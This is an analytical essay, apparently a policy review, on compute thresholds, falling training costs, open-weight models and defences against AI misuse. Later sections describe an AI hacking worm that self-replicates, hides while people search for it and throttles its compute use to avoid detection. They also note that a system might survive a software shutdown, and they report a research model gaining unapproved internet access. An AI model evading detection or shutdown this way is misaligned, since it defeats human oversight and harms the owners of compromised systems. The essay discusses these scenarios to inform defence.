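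This defence is reasonable if the filter catches the right models. Sara Hooker questions whether it does in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Erben and colleagues summarise Hooker's main objections: smaller models often outperform larger ones, better data and methods can improve a model without more compute, and neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific justification.

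They accept much of this but reply that the number doesn't have to mark a particular level of danger if its purpose is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For a small model that turns out to be dangerous, they point to the Commission's power to add models individually, though that power is useful only if someone has already noticed the model.

### Reasoning training

Heim's view of what to count changed within about a year. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text. Later adjustments usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most 14 per cent in the large models that they knew of. But DeepSeek then used about 20 per cent of R1's compute to improve the model's reasoning after pre-training. The Commission study, which cites this, recommends counting all computation that directly updates the released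 model. Its authors say they probably wouldn't have expected the change a year earlier.

Counting this compute doesn't solve the problem if a small amount of it makes a large difference. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77 per cent, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of the original pre-training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o1's total would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵. Both totals are above the EU's threshold and below the American one, and the small difference between them gives almost no sign that o1 is much more capable.

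The Commission study proposes reducing paperwork by letting companies leave out of their detailed records any operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. That makes sense for estimating total compute, but the records could then omit the step that turned GPT-4o into o1.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem because rules usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

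The problem with reasoning training may partly correct itself as developers use more compute for it. Epoch AI found that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and once it becomes a large part of the total, it will push more models over the threshold. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, the main method of reasoning training, as for pre-training when it made Grok 4, but this did not seem to improve the model much. If returns do fall like this, developers will need a lot of compute to make much more progress, and a threshold can detect compute use on that scale.

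### Inference scaling

A developer or user can also improve a trained model's answers by using more compute for each one, which is called inference scaling. Training thresholds don't count this compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold in the table, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the usual compute for each answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, gives a rule of thumb that explains these numbers. Each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to raising the exponent of the pre-training compute by about 0.7, so a 10,000-fold increase raises it from 24 to 26.8.

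Ord's February version warned that this "threatens to break" the whole approach, but by October he wrote only that it complicates the use of thresholds. Models above the threshold benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those that took a lot of compute to train. More inference also stops helping at some point, though developers keep finding ways to raise that limit.

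The objection is strongest for misuse. Few people could afford 10,000 times the normal cost for everyday work, but someone trying to make a chemical weapon might need only a few good answers. Inference scaling might help less with a weapon, though, because it helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A registry of large clusters wouldn't help much with oversight, because inference doesn't have to take place in one data centre.

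Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use extra inference. This would cover the model in the example but complicate the rules. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model's risks. That helps regulators judge the models they know about, but it doesn't help them find models below the threshold.

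### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning projected the growth of the world's AI compute and assumed that developers would divide it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028 they expect 165 above 10²⁵ (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Some of these would not come under European law because they will never be on sale in Europe. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify other developers' models, which the Act could cover.

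Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, because regulators have time to examine only a limited number of models. They also recommend reviewing it twice a year. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed o1. On Kumar and Manning's figures, it would have covered only two models in April 2025, fewer than the study's target of 10 to 20, and would cover too many within a few years.

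A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much computing power as that run, Kumar and Manning expect it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which is close to the study's target. But developers would find it harder to plan, since the threshold could move during a project. Leading companies could also influence it by choosing what to disclose about their own runs.

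A moving threshold also changes the rule's purpose. Regulators would see the newest abilities first, but a model above the threshold one year could be below it the next without being any less dangerous. Erben and colleagues accept this and would leave older abilities to other rules. Heim and Koessler had seen reasons to lower a threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and to raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless.

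### How to tell whether a threshold misses dangerous models

The clearest evidence that the compute threshold misses models that need oversight would be a model below it that causes serious harm, or that shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. If the Commission used its power to add a smaller model to the list, that would also officially record that the threshold had missed one.

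Regulators won't find many such cases if they test only models above the threshold. Those tests can show that the threshold includes harmless models, but not that it misses dangerous ones. Someone also has to test a sample of smaller models, with the tools and inference budgets that a determined user would give them. Erben and colleagues suggest catching false declarations by looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which would also be a good way to choose the sample.

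They also describe a trend that would make thresholds useless for acting before a model's release. Developers would keep reusing the same pre-trained models and make them much more capable with additional training that hardly increased total compute. They saw no sign of this trend in 2025, although o1 looks like one instance of it. If dangerous abilities keep appearing first in the models that took the most compute to train, as both Epoch AI and Ord think likely, a threshold will still give regulators an early look at those abilities.

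## How long cheaper training leaves this approach workable, and what could replace it

Export controls and compute thresholds both depend on dangerous models taking more chips to train than most people can get. Wiblin doubted this would last and told Heim he didn't believe compute governance would be anywhere near enough.

### Wiblin's calculation

In the interview, Wiblin cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. He asked when someone could train an equally good model for $100,000. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, or about ten halvings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

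Heim said training was getting cheaper for two reasons. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about once a year, by the best estimate he knew, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years. Together, these halve the cost 1.5 times a year, so ten halvings take about 6.7 years. Heim worked it out aloud and said seven to eight years.

People with more money wouldn't have to wait as long. At the same rate, $10 million would be enough after 2.2 years and $1 million after 4.4. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the three dates fall in mid-2025, summer 2027 and late 2029. Wiblin pointed out that an enormous number of organisations could spend $1 million or $10 million, and that anyone short of chips could run fewer of them for longer.

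He granted that GPT-4 was not very dangerous and said he worried more about its successors. But if each generation costs ten times as much to train as the last, it takes only 2.2 years longer to become as cheap. Any other obstacle that multiplies the cost by a fixed amount also adds a fixed delay, so one that made training four times as expensive would add 16 months. Wiblin concluded that governments had five or ten years before they would have to either control hardware much more heavily or accept that everyone could have such models.

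Heim accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the trends would continue, partly because good ideas may get harder to find. His figure for algorithmic progress came from image recognition, and he didn't know whether it held for language models. Leading companies had also stopped publishing their methods, so outsiders could no longer simply copy them. Chip memory was also growing much more slowly than chip speed. A 2023 chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes, while the largest models took up half a terabyte to a terabyte, so it took between seven and 25 chips just to hold one model.

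These are reasons to expect a delay, but some have an obvious workaround. A newcomer can distil an existing model instead of training one from raw text. Heim mentioned Alpaca, a model researchers had made this way a few months earlier.

### How fast training has become cheaper

Most later estimates for language models give a faster rate than Heim's figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

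Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This figure includes gains from better data and later stages of training as well as better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The table repeats Wiblin's calculation with each figure, keeping Heim's assumption about hardware.

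| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until $100,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Heim's figure, from image recognition | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, cited by Tadepalli | 2.7-fold | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2.6 |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60-fold | 1.6 |

If either of the last two rows were right, people could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 for $100,000 by the end of 2025.

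DeepSeek's V3, the best-known cheap model, was at least as good as the original GPT-4 on standard tests. In its technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said, earlier research and trial runs. Altman's $100 million figure for GPT-4 probably did include such costs, since Heim guessed that the final training run came to less than half of it.

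The cost of the final training run fell from under $50 million to $5.6 million in 21 months, or by up to 3.4-fold a year. Heim's assumptions imply a 2.8-fold annual fall, which was a little too slow, and the cost passed Wiblin's $10 million mark some months early. But a single model doesn't support the fastest estimates. V3 also shows how a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips, fewer than Heim's 5,000, and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below any threshold in law.

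The estimates disagree so much partly because few developers disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. It is also unclear what the estimates measure. Epoch AI notes that nearly six years passed between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model a million times as efficient, yet their designs don't look that different. Better training data, including text written by other models, probably explains much of the gain.

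In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They argue that most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger, chiefly the switch to the transformer. In their data, the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If they are right, a hobbyist would gain much less from progress than a large company does, whereas Wiblin's calculation gives both the same number of halvings.

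However, Gundlach and colleagues' finding is more reassuring about someone with one gaming card than about someone with $100,000. At DeepSeek's price, $100,000 rents 50,000 hours of chip time, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP on H100s. That is far above the 10¹⁸ where their experiments stopped, and close to the 10²³ at which they extrapolate to large gains.

### What the leaders gain

Heim's main reply was that cheaper training also helps whoever is ahead. He took the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) and told listeners to read it with "compute" in place of "data". Pilz, Heim and Brown later applied the idea to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). In their account, the cost of training a model to a given performance falls each year, which they call the access effect, while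 the performance that a given training budget buys rises, which they call the performance effect.

For example, training a program to sort images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. People with small budgets could then train one too, but someone who still spent $1,000 could do training that would have cost $200,000 at the old prices, so whoever has the larger budget stays ahead.

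Leading developers have also kept raising their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the cost of a leading training run quadruples every year, the cost of matching each year's best model must halve two more times than the previous year's did before it falls to $100,000. Two halvings take 16 months at Heim's rates, so the wait grows from 6.6 years for this year's model to eight years for next year's. Even if efficiency improved tenfold every year, the wait would grow by about six months a year.

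This supports Heim's claim that growth at the frontier allows more time, but it doesn't help with an ability that is dangerous in itself. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that only the largest developers can produce at first, then smaller companies some years later, and eventually individuals. X is still just as dangerous by that point, however far ahead the leaders are. Their lead helps only if they can use it to protect everyone else, which depends on whether the technology helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance). Tucker and colleagues reached the same conclusion about misuse in 2020.

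On some tasks, the lead that comes from a bigger budget also disappears as performance nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more has barely improved them since. Heim thought that small differences near the maximum could still matter a great deal. For example, a self-driving car that is 98 per cent reliable would go unused, and the first company to reach 100 per cent would win the market.

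### Running a model without training it

Wiblin's calculation is about training a model at home, but someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to train one. Many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Pilz and colleagues point out that a release is irreversible, because the developer can no longer impose conditions or end anyone's access.

The wait is then only months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Raschka (2026) put the gap on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The gap is longer for hacking and other computer security work. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October, matched the closed models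 of six to seven months before. All these gaps come from benchmarks, which developers can tune a model to do well on, so the gap in practical use may be wider.

The largest downloadable models still can't be run on a home computer because they need several data-centre chips, but anyone can rent those by the hour. Running these models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone make open models about three times as efficient to run each year, which cuts the cost tenfold in roughly two years.

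Open-weight models strengthen Wiblin's objection, but governments can still regulate some of the companies that train them. Only a few companies can afford to train a model that is four months behind the best, and a government that knows who they are can require tests before they release it. It can require this only of companies under its own laws, though. The makers of Kimi and GLM are Chinese, so what they can release depends partly on China's access to chips.

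### Defence by better models

Wiblin's answer was what he called "sentinel AIs". Governments and large companies would use the most capable models to monitor the internet constantly and stop anyone who began to do serious harm with a weaker one. He found the prospect terrifying because people think and hold meetings far too slowly to take part in such a conflict, so they would have to let machines attack other machines without human approval.

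Wiblin and Harris write in their introduction to the episode that both men think this is the only lasting approach. Heim was more guarded in the conversation. He said they were speculating, that defence might turn out to be "more manual", and that some kinds of attack give the attacker a big advantage. He hoped defenders would have the best systems, and thought it likely. He also expected few people to want to do harm, just as most people who could buy a gun don't shoot anyone.

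Wiblin tested the idea against the example of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worms he remembered from his childhood used one or a few security flaws and died out once people fixed those flaws. An AI system trained for hacking could keep finding new flaws, run more copies of itself on the computers it captured, and lie idle while people searched for it.

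Heim thought data centres would notice a worm that used much of their computing power. They try to keep their chips busy, at 80 per cent of capacity or more by his guess, so the worm would have to displace paying customers' work. He compared it to malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on people's laptops, which victims discovered because their machines slowed down. But some of the malware's makers then limited it to 20 per cent of the processor to avoid detection, and a worm that could run slowly could do the same.

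Heim wanted data centres to have a big red off switch in case monitoring failed. It would cut the power, because a sophisticated system might survive an attempt to stop it through software. But engineers build data centres with batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. The switch would also be dangerous, since the wrong person or an AI system could press it. Wiblin suggested adding a yellow button that would wipe the machines and restore them to an earlier, safe state. People would be more willing to press that one because they would lose less by doing so.

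Both men preferred to catch such a system before its release. Heim wanted developers to test new models on computers with no internet connection, and not to release any that could copy themselves. He expected some warning, because models would be able to copy themselves with a person's help before they could do it alone. He also passed on a colleague's proposal that developers tell the public which security flaws a model can exploit, and release it only after people have fixed them. Wiblin suggested a deadline of one to six months, but Heim wanted governments to be able to refuse a release altogether.

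Wiblin saw two weaknesses in this plan. Defenders have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one, and the world may not have enough system administrators to install the fixes.

### What existed by late 2026

Anthropic did something close to what the colleague proposed in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

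The head start was short. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Open-weight models have no such protection once someone removes their safeguards. If they stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one would match Mythos Preview by about November, although a jump that far above the trend might take longer. Anthropic also chose the organisations and dates itself, whereas Heim wanted governments to make the final decision.

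OpenAI has built something like the isolated testing and the off switch. It describes both in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which followed an incident in September when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This switch is narrower than Heim's because it covers only OpenAI's own jobs, so it would not stop a worm in someone else's data centre.

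In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Heim recommended some measures of this kind, such as security standards for data centres and keeping power stations and other critical infrastructure off the internet. These measures help whichever model an attacker has, and they don't require anyone to let AI systems fight without human supervision. But they depend on institutions that often change slowly, the same difficulty as the shortage of administrators Wiblin raised.

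For computer security, the best measure of whether defenders are staying ahead would be the time from a leading model's discovery of a flaw until most affected machines have the fix. If that is reliably shorter than the six or seven months open-weight models take to catch up, early access is working. The number of flaws found is a much weaker measure, because attackers can still use a flaw until it is fixed. It would also help to know whether successful attacks use flaws that defenders already knew about, which would mean repairs are too slow. If attackers keep using flaws that the best models missed, better models are not giving defenders the advantage Heim hoped for.

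Biological weaknesses can't be fixed with an update, as software flaws can. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not yield a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design, and they want governments to restrict such abilities early. Chip controls may not be able to do that, because AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor that is their example of a specialised system, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a single H100 could perform in about three days.
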